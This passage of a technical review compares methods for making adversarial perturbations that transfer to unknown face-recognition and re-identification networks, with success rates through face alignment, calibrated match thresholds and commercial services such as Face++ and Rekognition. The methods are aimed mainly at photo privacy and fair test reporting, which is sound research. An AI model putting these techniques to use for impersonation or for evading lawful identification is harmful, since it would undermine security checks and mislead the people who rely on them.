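- Dropout sets a random part of each convolutional layer's output to zero, with a new choice at every iteration. The attack then faces a slightly different network each time. Zhong and Deng call their version DFANet.

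Varying the inputs is the same computation as vaccination, but here its only purpose is to make the perturbation less dependent on one network. Zhong and Deng also tried adding Gaussian noise to the inputs, which had little effect.

They repeated the experiment with networks that differed in training loss or architecture instead of training data. The table gives the mean success rate, in per cent, over the twelve surrogate–target pairs in each experiment. Every attack used the embedding loss.

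| Method | Different training collections | Different training losses | Different architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iteration | 27.8 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| Momentum | 39.1 | 39.2 | 37.1 |
| Dropout | 63.5 | 64.4 | 48.1 |
| Momentum and varied inputs | 78.7 | 85.6 | 81.9 |
| Momentum, varied inputs and dropout | 88.3 | 90.7 | 88.5 |

Momentum raises the averages by 11 to 18 percentage points, and varying the inputs as well adds about 40 or more. These gains are much larger than most differences between losses and step rules in white-box tests, so varying the inputs should take priority over fine-tuning the step size when a perturbation has to work on an unknown face network.

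Dropout's contribution is harder to judge because Zhong and Deng ran the dropout versions for 1,500 iterations but do not say how many they used for varied inputs in this comparison. In a separate test with one surrogate, both methods improved with more iterations. The version with dropout did worse at first but then overtook the other, so dropout seems to help only in long runs.

The dropout rate also needs tuning. Success rose with the rate at first, then fell, because a network that loses too many of its outputs can no longer recognise faces, which makes its gradient useless. The chosen rates were 10% for ResNet-50 and 2.5% for the smaller MobileNet.

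These methods are somewhat weaker on the surrogate. With varied inputs or dropout, the distance on the surrogate fluctuated and ended higher than with plain iteration, while the distances on the other networks ended lower. Ranking the methods by white-box strength would therefore put them in the wrong order for transfer.

### Several surrogates

An attacker who has several networks can maximise the sum or average of their losses. The selective loss of Oh and colleagues takes this form when the perturbation is not meant to help any network.

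A simplified calculation shows why it works and why the gains diminish. Suppose every network's gradient has length one and consists of a shared part s and a private part at right angles to it, and that the private parts of different networks are also at right angles to each other. Averaging K gradients leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the private part by a factor of √K. The cosine between this average and the gradient of a new network is then

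‖s‖² / √(‖s‖² + (1 − ‖s‖²)/K).

If the shared part makes up 20% of the squared length, the cosine is 0.20 with one surrogate and 0.29 with three, and adding more surrogates cannot raise it above 0.45. By the earlier rule, the norm needed to cross the new network's boundary is 5 times the minimum distance with one surrogate and 3.4 times with three, and it cannot fall below 2.2 times.

Real surrogates are less independent than this, particularly if they share an architecture or training data. Zhong and Deng combined three ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training loss and attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service, using momentum and varied inputs. When the threshold was set to accept one impostor in 1,000, 80.5% to 86.5% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the training dataset. At one impostor in 100,000, 51.9% to 68.5% succeeded. Adding dropout raised these rates by about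 2 to 5 percentage points. They didn't report results for a single surrogate on Face++, so these figures show that the combination works but not how much the extra networks contribute.

### Which face networks share perturbations

Yang and colleagues used each of their 15 ordinarily trained face verifiers as the surrogate for attacking the other 14, with FGS, BI, MI-FGSM and an attack of their own. They allowed changes of up to 8 levels under L∞ and a root-mean-square change of up to 4 levels under L2, and ran the iterative attacks for 100 steps. They show the 210 success rates for each attack as heat maps and describe the main patterns, but do not rank FGS, BI and MI-FGSM against each other.

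Their own attack, landmark-guided cutout (LGC), did better than those three. It adds a form of varied input to MI-FGSM:

1. Find the landmarks of the face, such as points around the eyes and nose.
2. At each iteration, choose four landmarks at random and black out a square of 7 × 7 pixels around each.
3. Compute the gradient through the masked image and take the usual MI-FGSM step.

Yang and colleagues designed LGC after comparing maps of the image regions that most influence each network's output. Ordinary image classifiers tend to rely on similar regions, but the face networks relied on different parts of the same face. LGC covers a few prominent points with squares, which prevents the perturbation from depending too heavily on the region the surrogate relies on most. The squares cover at most 1.6% of a 112 × 112 crop, so even a small amount of variation helps. Yang and colleagues also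 report that LGC beat an attack that covers random parts of the image and improved two other transfer attacks.

Perturbations transferred well between networks from the same architecture family, and between networks trained with similar margin losses. Zhong and Deng also found better transfer between similar architectures. With plain iteration, 52.1% of the perturbations made on SENet-50 worked on ResNet-50, which uses the same kind of block, but only 15.3% worked on Inception-ResNet.

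Perturbations made on FaceNet were the hardest to transfer. Yang and colleagues mention both its Inception-ResNet architecture and its triplet loss, which trains a network to place two photographs of one person closer together than photographs of different people. The loss alone is unlikely to be the cause, because when Zhong and Deng varied only the training loss, the network trained with triplet loss was the best surrogate, with 27.2% to 61.3% success under plain iteration. FaceNet's architecture or training data may explain more.

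Transfer also depends on direction. Perturbations made for the triplet network succeeded on the ArcFace network in 61.3% of cases, but those made for the ArcFace network succeeded on the triplet network in only 7.9%. The angle between the two networks' gradients at the original photograph is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the difference. Possible causes include the distance to each network's threshold and how each gradient changes direction during the run. Because the rates can differ this much, a tester should report both directions.

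The two studies' results differ on small networks. Yang and colleagues found MobileNet and ShuffleNet easy to fool with perturbations made on other networks, but Zhong and Deng found MobileNet harder to fool than ResNet-50. With Inception-ResNet as the surrogate, plain iteration succeeded on 9.3% of pairs against MobileNet and 18.5% against ResNet-50. Thresholds may explain part of the difference. Zhong and Deng gave every network the same false-match rate, while Yang and colleagues chose each threshold for accuracy, which gave the small networks high thresholds that make impersonation easier. But high thresholds cannot explain why the small networks were also easy to dodge.

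Yang and colleagues found impersonation harder than dodging in these tests, although it took smaller perturbations in most of their white-box tests. This is probably because the part of the perturbation specific to the surrogate moves the other network's embedding in a more or less arbitrary direction. Almost any large movement takes a face away from its own reference photograph, which is all dodging requires, whereas impersonation requires one of the very few movements towards a chosen stranger.

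Their results are also the only evidence here on signed and raw gradients, since their one-step attack corresponds to FGV under L2 and to FGS under L∞. They report that perturbations generalise very similarly under the two norms, so the 2017 advantage of raw gradients over signed ones may not carry over to other networks.

### Person re-identification

Researchers measure the success of re-identification by mean average precision (mAP). For each probe, they go down the ranked gallery and, at each correct image, record the share of images up to that rank that are correct. The average of these shares is the probe's average precision, and mAP is the mean over all probes. If a probe has two correct images in the gallery, at ranks 1 and 4, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and its average precision is 75%. If an attack pushes them to ranks 10 and 20, the shares are 1/10 and 2/20, and its average precision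 drops to 10%. A stronger dodging perturbation lowers mAP more.

*Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification* tests dodging by changing the gallery images by up to 5 levels. The iterative attacks take six steps of one level each. The table shows mAP in per cent on Market-1501, a public collection of pedestrian images, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. HACNN and Mancs are more elaborate networks that learn which parts of the image to emphasise.

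| Tested network | No perturbation | FGS | BI | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 77.5 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 78.2 | 33.7 | 25.1 | 22.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.1 | 36.4 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| ResNet-50, triplet loss | 67.9 | 30.5 | 24.1 | 21.4 |
| HACNN | 75.3 | 44.0 | 43.5 | 38.0 |
| Mancs | 82.5 | 43.5 | 34.7 | 30.9 |

Of the three attacks, BI is the strongest on the surrogate, but MI-FGSM is the strongest on every other network. MI-FGSM gave the lowest mAP in all 40 of the study's transfer comparisons, which used four surrogates and two image collections.

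The study concludes that iterative attacks transfer better than FGS, contrary to earlier findings on image classifiers. BI transfers better than FGS in 30 of the 40 comparisons. In the other ten, either the surrogate is the network trained with triplet loss or the target is HACNN. BI therefore seems to lose its advantage over FGS when the surrogate and target have less in common, as one would expect if it overfits to the surrogate.

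The study also describes HACNN and Mancs as more robust than the other networks. But it never used their gradients, so they may have done better only because they resemble the surrogates less. A white-box test would be needed to tell whether they are more robust.

Using three surrogates helped considerably. The next table gives Market-1501 results for each attack, comparing the best single surrogate with the average of the distances from three networks. The tested network was never among the surrogates.

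| Tested network | BI, best single | BI, three | MI-FGSM, best single | MI-FGSM, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.7 | 14.6 | 22.3 | 14.9 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 25.1 | 17.0 | 22.2 | 17.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 29.4 | 21.2 | 25.5 | 20.7 |
| ResNet-50, triplet loss | 24.1 | 16.5 | 21.4 | 16.7 |

The gain is 8 to 10 points for BI and 5 to 7 for MI-FGSM. With three surrogates, momentum makes little difference on these four networks, perhaps because momentum and multiple surrogates remove some of the same surrogate-specific patterns. Momentum still helped against HACNN, where the lowest mAP with three surrogates was 32.6 for BI and 30.5 for MI-FGSM.

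Changing the distance measure also weakens the attack. In the study, the system found more of the correct images when perturbations were computed for the Euclidean distance and the search used a learned distance, or the other way round, even though the network was the same. An operator could therefore reduce a perturbation's effect without retraining the network.

In the study, retraining ResNet-50 with perturbed images added to the training set raised its mAP on images perturbed with DenseNet-121 from 24.7 to 70.5, and lowered its mAP on unperturbed images by less than one point. The test images were made using the original networks' gradients, so this is also a transfer test. It shows that retraining helps against existing perturbations, such as those in photographs posted years ago, but it does not show that the retrained network would resist an attack on its own gradients.

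### The 2026 benchmark on image classifiers

The studies above date from 2019 and 2020. More recently, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed over a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They perturbed 1,000 everyday photographs using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an L∞ budget of 16 levels. Iterative attacks took ten steps of 1.6 levels. The table groups the tested networks and gives average success rates in per cent. VMI-FGSM is a version of MI-FGSM that uses the average gradient over random points near the current image.

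| Attack | The surrogate itself | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGS | 49.2 | 45.2 | 16.0 | 28.9 |
| BI | 99.6 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 24.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 65.0 | 46.7 | 40.8 |

BI fooled the surrogate twice as often as FGS but did worse on all twelve other networks and defences. Wang and colleagues include the surrogate in their overall averages, which reduces FGS's lead over BI from 7.0 points (28.7% against 21.7%) to 2.6 points (30.3% against 27.7%).

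BI may be weaker partly because its perturbations are smaller. Its ten steps of 1.6 levels move a value by 16 only if they all go in the same direction. A value that rises in eight steps and falls in two ends up 9.6 levels from where it started, whereas FGS moves every value with a nonzero gradient by 16. Momentum reduces such reversals, so MI-FGSM probably makes larger changes than BI as well as better-directed ones. Reporting the L2 norm of each perturbation would help to separate the effects of size and direction.

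Momentum also helped in the benchmark, but the order of FGS and BI was the reverse of that in most of the face and re-identification tests. Those tests used smaller budgets, and all the re-identification comparisons and half of Zhong and Deng's also used embedding distances instead of labels. Any of these differences could have affected the order. A tester with only one surrogate who is choosing between FGS and BI has reason to run both, but MI-FGSM beat both in the benchmark and in every re-identification comparison, with almost no more computation than BI.

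The transformers were much harder to fool than the other convolutional networks, even with VMI-FGSM. This matters to anyone who protects photographs using an older convolutional surrogate, since some face recognisers are now transformers. The result does not show that transformers are robust, because none of the perturbations were computed from a transformer's gradients.

Momentum alone is still far from reliable on face networks. In the compression test of *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, MI-FGSM with the same budget of 16 levels succeeded only a little more than half the time, even at the mildest setting.

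## Testing through face detection, alignment and a match threshold

In the compression test of MI-FGSM, each recogniser received the whole photograph, shrunk to the network's input size. In deployed face recognisers, software called the front end almost always finds, straightens and crops the face first, and the perturbation has to still work after all of these steps.

### From photograph to match decision

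*A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) describes a typical front end:

1. A detector, in this case RetinaFace, finds the face and estimates the positions of five landmarks on it.
2. The software fits a similarity transform, which can shift, rotate and rescale the picture but not stretch it, so that the landmarks fall as close as possible to five fixed positions in a template of 112 × 112 pixels.
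3. It resamples the photograph under this transform and crops it to the template, with the eyes level.

The usual fit solves

minimise Σ ‖a·R·p(i) + b − q(i)‖² over a, R and b,

where p(i) is a detected landmark, q(i) its position in the template, R a rotation, a the scale and b the shift. The recogniser then compares the crop's embedding with a reference. The tests below use cosine similarity, so a match is a value above the threshold.

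*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, a preprint that Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın released in November 2026, surveys how thirteen face-privacy methods published since 2021 were tested. Seven tests used the whole image, four cropped the detector's bounding box without aligning the face, and one had no documented front end. Only the test of TIP-IM, an iterative attack from 2021 that steers a face towards those of other people, detected and aligned the face. Three of the methods have no public evaluation code, so for those the survey relies on the attack code or the paper.

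These choices make published success rates hard to compare. Two of the surveyed papers tested the same method on the same dataset at the same stated thresholds, but one reports 77.0% success against IRSE50 and the other 53.3%. Neither documents the cause of the difference.

### The same files through two front ends

Parlayıcı and colleagues perturbed each photograph once and scored the same file twice, once after shrinking the whole photograph and once after detecting, aligning and cropping the face. They used three of their four recognisers as surrogates and the fourth as the target, and averaged the results over the four choices of target. Dodging succeeded if the perturbed photograph no longer matched the original after the same preprocessing, or if the detector found no face. For each type of preprocessing, they set the threshold so that 1% of pairs of different people would match.

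They also scored the files on three newer recognisers whose gradients no attack had used. The table gives dodging success in per cent.

| Perturbation | Recognisers | Whole photograph | Aligned crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | four older | 54.8 | 24.4 |
| Budget-allocating attack | four older | 92.9 | 86.0 |
| TIP-IM | four older | 17.8 | 42.9 |
| MI-FGSM | three newer | 40.9 | 1.9 |
| Budget-allocating attack | three newer | 75.5 | 35.1 |

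MI-FGSM loses more than half of its successes on the older recognisers and nearly all of them on the newer ones. TIP-IM improves because it computes its perturbation on the aligned crop and then pastes it back into the photograph, so the whole-photograph test doesn't match the conditions of its attack. Parlayıcı and colleagues predicted TIP-IM's improvement before running the test, and it appeared on all four targets.

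The 30-point drop for MI-FGSM is probably an overestimate. FaceNet was a weaker surrogate in the main run because it received wrongly normalised images. With correct inputs and 300 photographs per target, success fell from 60.2% to 38.3% on the older recognisers, a drop of 22 points. On the newer ones it fell from 45.9% to 8.2%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the mistake.

The correction lowers the success rate of the researchers' own budget-allocating attack, so they probably did not choose it to make that attack look better. Still, MI-FGSM and TIP-IM are better evidence for the effect of the front end, because other researchers designed them.

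### Why the sampling points matter

The photographs in the main test were 256 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole photograph to 112 pixels takes one sample every 2.29 pixels. The aligned crop covers a region about 199 pixels wide, so shrinking it to the same size takes one sample every 1.78 pixels, and the face reaches the network 1.28 times as large as it does when the whole photograph is shrunk.

Suppose a simplified resize keeps every second pixel in a row and discards the others. The discarded pixels have a gradient of zero, so a signed method leaves them unchanged and may change each kept pixel by 16 levels. If the front end then moves its sampling points by one pixel, it keeps only unchanged pixels and the network receives no perturbation. A real resize blends neighbouring pixels, so the loss is less extreme. A perturbation made of broad patches would survive the shift because neighbouring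 pixels change by similar amounts.

Parlayıcı and colleagues tested this by moving the sampling points while keeping the scale and crop the same. Half an output pixel is about 1.14 pixels in the original photograph. The table gives MI-FGSM's dodging success rate on 200 photographs, in per cent.

| Target | No shift | Quarter-pixel shift | Half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 10.5 |
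| IRSE50 | 47.5 | 13.5 | 3.0 |
| MobileFace | 57.5 | 22.5 | 5.5 |
| FaceNet | 47.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 |

The half-pixel shift lowers MI-FGSM's success rate by 55.5 points on IR152, but lowers the budget-allocating attack's by at most 3.5 points on any target. The two attacks differ in how fine their patterns are. When the researchers computed MI-FGSM's perturbation at 128 × 128 pixels and enlarged it to 256 × 256, the average loss from the shift fell from 30.0 points to 4.5, and the success rate without a shift rose slightly, from 59.3% to 62.9%. At 64 × 64 pixels the loss almost disappeared, but the success rate without a shift was only 42.9%.

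Coarse perturbations can still fail when the face changes size. Against IR152, the budget-allocating attack succeeded on 95.3% of photographs when the crop had the scale the attack was designed for, but on only 52.3% when the face was 1.47 times as large.

The researchers also added the parts of the front end one at a time. MI-FGSM dropped 4.7 points with cropping, 26.6 with resampling and 1.5 with rotation. The amounts depend on the order of the steps, but resampling is clearly the main cause. An operator can therefore weaken a perturbation without cutting away the perturbed area.

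### When a shared grid looks like transfer

Three of the four older recognisers take 112 × 112 pixel images, so in a whole-photograph test all three receive the same pixels. A perturbation tuned to those pixels can succeed on the target partly because the target uses the same pixel grid as the surrogates. The result looks like transfer to an unknown recogniser, although the attack had access to the exact image that the recogniser would receive.

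FaceNet takes 160 × 160 pixels, so it samples the photograph at different positions from the other three networks. In the main run, MI-FGSM lost only 2.7 points under alignment on FaceNet, compared with 26.0 to 53.4 on the others. In a separate test, Parlayıcı and colleagues made FaceNet sample at the same positions as the other networks, and MI-FGSM's drop under alignment grew from 9.5 to 28.5 points.

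The same effect may have raised some transfer rates in the tests by Yang and colleagues, who perturbed ready-made face crops. Those rates are still valid for an attacker who controls the crop, for instance by feeding it directly to the network, but the owner of a photograph usually doesn't control it.

### Computing the perturbation through alignment

The remedy is to include face alignment in the gradient ascent, so that the perturbation is optimised to work on aligned faces. *LowKey* (2021), an early tool for protecting photographs on social media, already did this.

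Parlayıcı and colleagues take the gradient through the alignment but not through the detector. Instead, they move the landmarks by a small random amount at every iteration, because the detector will not find exactly the same points again. In about half the iterations they use the whole photograph, so the perturbation works with either front end. MI-FGSM's success rate on aligned crops rose from 24.4% to 74.6% on the older recognisers and from 1.9% to 47.3% on the newer ones.

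For the budget-allocating attack, random rescaling without landmarks gave about half of the improvement. Training for both front ends also lowers success on aligned crops. On one newer recogniser, MI-FGSM succeeded on 60.3% of them with the mixed procedure and 75.3% with alignment only. But the alignment-only version was 19 points worse on whole photographs, so the mixed procedure makes sense only for someone who doesn't know which front end to expect.

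*Unlearnable Faces* (2026) also computes perturbations through cropping and resizing, but they are meant to spoil a recogniser that someone later trains on the photographs. The paper's results don't measure how well the perturbations dodge an existing recogniser.

Parlayıcı and colleagues didn't test DeepFool or GAMAN. The 2017 cropping test weakened both methods, and it also changed the scale and the sampling points. Both would therefore likely be weaker under alignment, but we don't know by how much.

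### Setting a match threshold

A verifier's threshold determines how often it wrongly matches two different people. To allow 1% false matches, a tester computes the similarities of many pairs of different people and sets the threshold so that 99% of those similarities fall below it. Parlayıcı and colleagues used 500 unperturbed photographs, which form 124,750 pairs, and repeated the calculation for each recogniser and front end.

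Ten of the thirteen methods in the survey instead used the same four constants. The earliest code found to contain them dates from July 2021, and no paper explains how they were obtained. The table compares the constants with the calibrated thresholds and gives the share of false matches the constants allow.

| Recogniser | Inherited threshold | Calibrated, aligned | Calibrated, whole | False matches, aligned | False matches, whole |
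|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.8% | 5.4% |

On aligned crops, the constants give a false-match rate fairly close to the intended 1%. On whole photographs the rate is 2.3% to 5.4%, because shared backgrounds and framing make different people's embeddings more similar. The main photo collection has no identity labels, so the researchers assumed that every pair showed different people. They repeated the test on labelled photographs of 500 people and again found more false matches on whole photographs (1.5% to 8.9%) than on aligned crops (0.5% to 2.0%).

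A match threshold that is too low understates the success of dodging and overstates the success of impersonation. Suppose MobileFace gives a whole photograph and its reference a similarity of 0.35, which is a match at the inherited threshold of 0.302 but not at the calibrated 0.402. Using the inherited threshold would wrongly count a dodging attempt as a failure or an impersonation attempt as a success.

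When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two makeup-based impersonation methods on whole photographs, calibrating the match thresholds cut success from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM. Even before calibration, DiffAM's result was far below the 75.8% reported in its original paper, and they could explain only a small part of that gap. The comparison therefore shows how much the threshold matters, but it can't be used to correct DiffAM's published score.

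With calibrated thresholds, alignment did not clearly reduce impersonation success. The change for AMT-GAN was too small to distinguish from zero, and DiffAM's success rose by 8.1 points. The large front-end losses above apply only to dodging.

### The paired cosine shift

A success rate counts only the photographs whose similarity falls below the match threshold. With IR152's calibrated thresholds, a photograph whose similarity rises from 0.20 on the whole image to 0.35 on the aligned crop changes from a success to a failure. A photograph whose similarity rises from 0 to 0.15 remains a success, although its perturbation has lost the same amount of effect.

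To measure the loss in both cases, Parlayıcı and colleagues start from the margin by which dodging succeeds. For a front end with threshold τ, it is

m = τ − cos,

where cos is the similarity between the perturbed photograph and the original. Moving from the whole photograph to the aligned crop changes the margin by

Δm = (τ_aligned − τ_whole) − (cos_aligned − cos_whole).

An unperturbed photograph has a similarity of one to itself in both tests, so its margin changes by τ_aligned − τ_whole. This part comes only from the thresholds. Subtracting it leaves the paired cosine shift,

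Δcos = cos_whole − cos_aligned.

A negative shift means the perturbed photograph is more similar to its original after alignment, so the whole-photograph test overstated the protection. Both photographs in the IR152 example have a shift of −0.15.

The thresholds also cancel when the reference is a different photograph of the person, but the unperturbed similarities then no longer equal one. So the tester has to measure them too, and compare how much the perturbation lowers the similarity under each front end.

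In the main run, MI-FGSM's average shift was −0.109 on the four older recognisers and −0.239 on the newer ones. In a separate comparison, where each attack had a budget of 16 levels and 50 steps, the average shift was −0.046 for MI-FGSM and +0.184 for TIP-IM. TIP-IM still used more computation because it examined ten possible targets at every step.

The shift on MobileFace had the opposite sign to the shift on the other three recognisers in five of six combinations of attack and photo collection. It was between +0.136 and +0.244 for the budget-allocating attack. MobileFace gives different people much higher similarity scores on whole photographs than on aligned crops, which leaves an attack less room to lower the similarity on whole photographs. This may explain the result for ordinary attacks, but it explains little for attacks computed through alignment. Averages over the four recognisers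 hide this disagreement, so testers should publish the shift for each one.

The shift alone also doesn't show how many people a system would fail to identify, because that depends on the threshold and the reference photographs. In a test on 142 people, MI-FGSM's success rate on aligned crops was about 37% against the original photograph and 65% against a set of up to nine other photographs, where success required that none of them match. Each of the two tests had its own calibrated threshold. Some photographs in the second test might have failed to match even without a perturbation, so its result needs to be compared with the result for unperturbed photographs.

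### Different detectors

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested what happens when the attacker and the operator use different face detectors. They perturbed 3,000 photographs of 300 people with MI-FGSM, LowKey and TIP-IM, using seven detectors and four pixel interpolation methods. They used the same ArcFace network for the attacks and the tests, so the attacker always knew the recogniser.

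The table shows MI-FGSM's results when the attacker used the MTCNN detector. Similarity is the average cosine between a perturbed photograph and its original. The researchers set each system's match threshold to give a 5% false match rate.

| Operator's detector | Similarity | Dodging success |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | −0.16 | 100% |
| RetinaFace | 0.13 | 98% |
| YOLOv8 | 0.16 | 98% |
| OpenCV | 0.36 | 69% |
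| Centerface | 0.44 | 95% |
| Dlib | 0.52 | 97% |
| MediaPipe | 0.54 | 96% |

Changing the detector always weakened the perturbation, but dodging success did not always fall as similarity rose. Dodging succeeded more often with Dlib than with OpenCV despite higher similarity, probably because the Dlib system had a higher match threshold. LowKey's success rate had the largest drop in the study, from 100% to 22%, when the operator used OpenCV and the attacker used MediaPipe or Centerface.

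In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, by contrast, the choice of detector made little difference. MI-FGSM succeeded on 24.4% of photographs with MTCNN and 25.2% with RetinaFace. The two studies' findings differ because Croft and colleagues left out alignment. Two detectors can draw very different boxes around a face, but if they place the five landmarks similarly, alignment produces nearly the same crop. Croft and colleagues' 2025 results are therefore more relevant to systems that use the box directly.

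The studies' results also differ when the perturbation disturbs the detector. Croft and colleagues reran MTCNN on the perturbed photographs and found that the box had moved slightly. MI-FGSM's average similarity rose from −0.16 to zero, so the attack was weaker. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' test, by contrast, moving the landmarks raised MI-FGSM's success by 1.8 points.

The results differ because the attacks computed their perturbations over different image areas. Croft and colleagues tuned theirs to one exact box, so any movement reduced its effect. Parlayıcı and colleagues tuned theirs to the whole photograph, so moving the crop did not weaken it in that way. The move also left the face slightly misaligned, and *ARoFace* (2024) reports that even mild alignment errors can disrupt recognition of low-quality faces.

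The choice of interpolation mattered much less. When the attack used bilinear, bicubic or area interpolation, the operator's choice changed MI-FGSM's average similarity by at most 0.05. This is compatible with the large effect of resampling in the 2026 preprint, because a different interpolation method blends neighbouring pixels differently but doesn't change the crop or its scale. When MI-FGSM was computed through nearest-neighbour interpolation, similarity stayed at 0.87 or above in every test, even when the operator also used nearest-neighbour. Since that attack failed even with matching interpolation, it cannot show how well a perturbation survives a change of interpolation.

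The size of the perturbations in the 2025 study is also uncertain, because the stated limits and the reported signal-to-noise ratio cannot both be right. Croft and colleagues state limits of 8 levels for MI-FGSM and LowKey and 12 for TIP-IM, but they report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 12.5 decibels, which on the usual scale would require a root-mean-square change of about 60 levels.

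### Commercial services

Parlayıcı and colleagues also scored about 100 photographs on two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon Rekognition. The table compares the percentage of successful dodging attempts on these services with the results of the two laboratory tests on IR152. The Rekognition figures use a similarity threshold of 80.

| Perturbation | Laboratory, whole | Laboratory, aligned | Face++ | Rekognition |
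|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0 | 13.0 | 13.1 | 8.0 |
| MI-FGSM, computed through alignment | 76.0 | 65.0 | 56.6 | 54.0 |
| Budget-allocating attack | 100.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 | 18.0 |
| Budget-allocating, computed through alignment | 99.0 | 99.0 | 88.9 | 74.0 |

The aligned laboratory test was the better predictor of results on both services, but it still greatly overestimated the success of the budget-allocating attack on Rekognition. The remaining difference could come from the services' unknown recognisers or from their own front ends.

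CompareFaces, the Rekognition function used here, has a default similarity threshold of 80%, according to documentation from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS recommends 99% where highly accurate matches are important. A higher threshold makes dodging easier, so raising it to 90% increased MI-FGSM's success rate from 8% to 13% and the budget-allocating attack's from 18% to 32%. None of the 300 pairs of different people scored above 10, so the 1% rule could not narrow the choice to one threshold.

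*LowKey* reported much stronger protection in 2021. When users had perturbed the photographs in the gallery, Rekognition ranked the right person first for 0.6% of new photographs and among the first 50 matches for 2.4%. Microsoft Azure recognised 0.1%. These rates are not comparable with the 2026 results because they come from gallery searches with no match threshold, and the services may have changed since.

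### What a fair test report must state

*Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) found that many face-recognition papers lack detailed information about preprocessing. For ArcFace, its authors had to estimate the landmark positions from six example pictures. Reports on perturbations need that information and several settings of the attack:

- The loss, including which wrong identity or reference embedding the attack uses, and whether the aim is dodging or impersonation.
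- The norm that limits the perturbation, the range of pixel values and the order of projection and clipping.
- The budget, together with the average norm that the finished perturbations reached.
- The number of steps, their size and whether they use the gradient or its sign, as well as any momentum or random changes to the input.
- The stopping rule, and whether the tester kept the last image or the best one.
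- The front end used for the attack and the one used for the test, with the detector, landmark template, input size and interpolation method, and how the tester counted photographs without a detected face.
- The threshold, the false-match rate it produces on that front end and the photographs used to set it.
- The reference images, including whether they are the original photograph or other pictures of the person, how many there are and how often unperturbed photographs match them.
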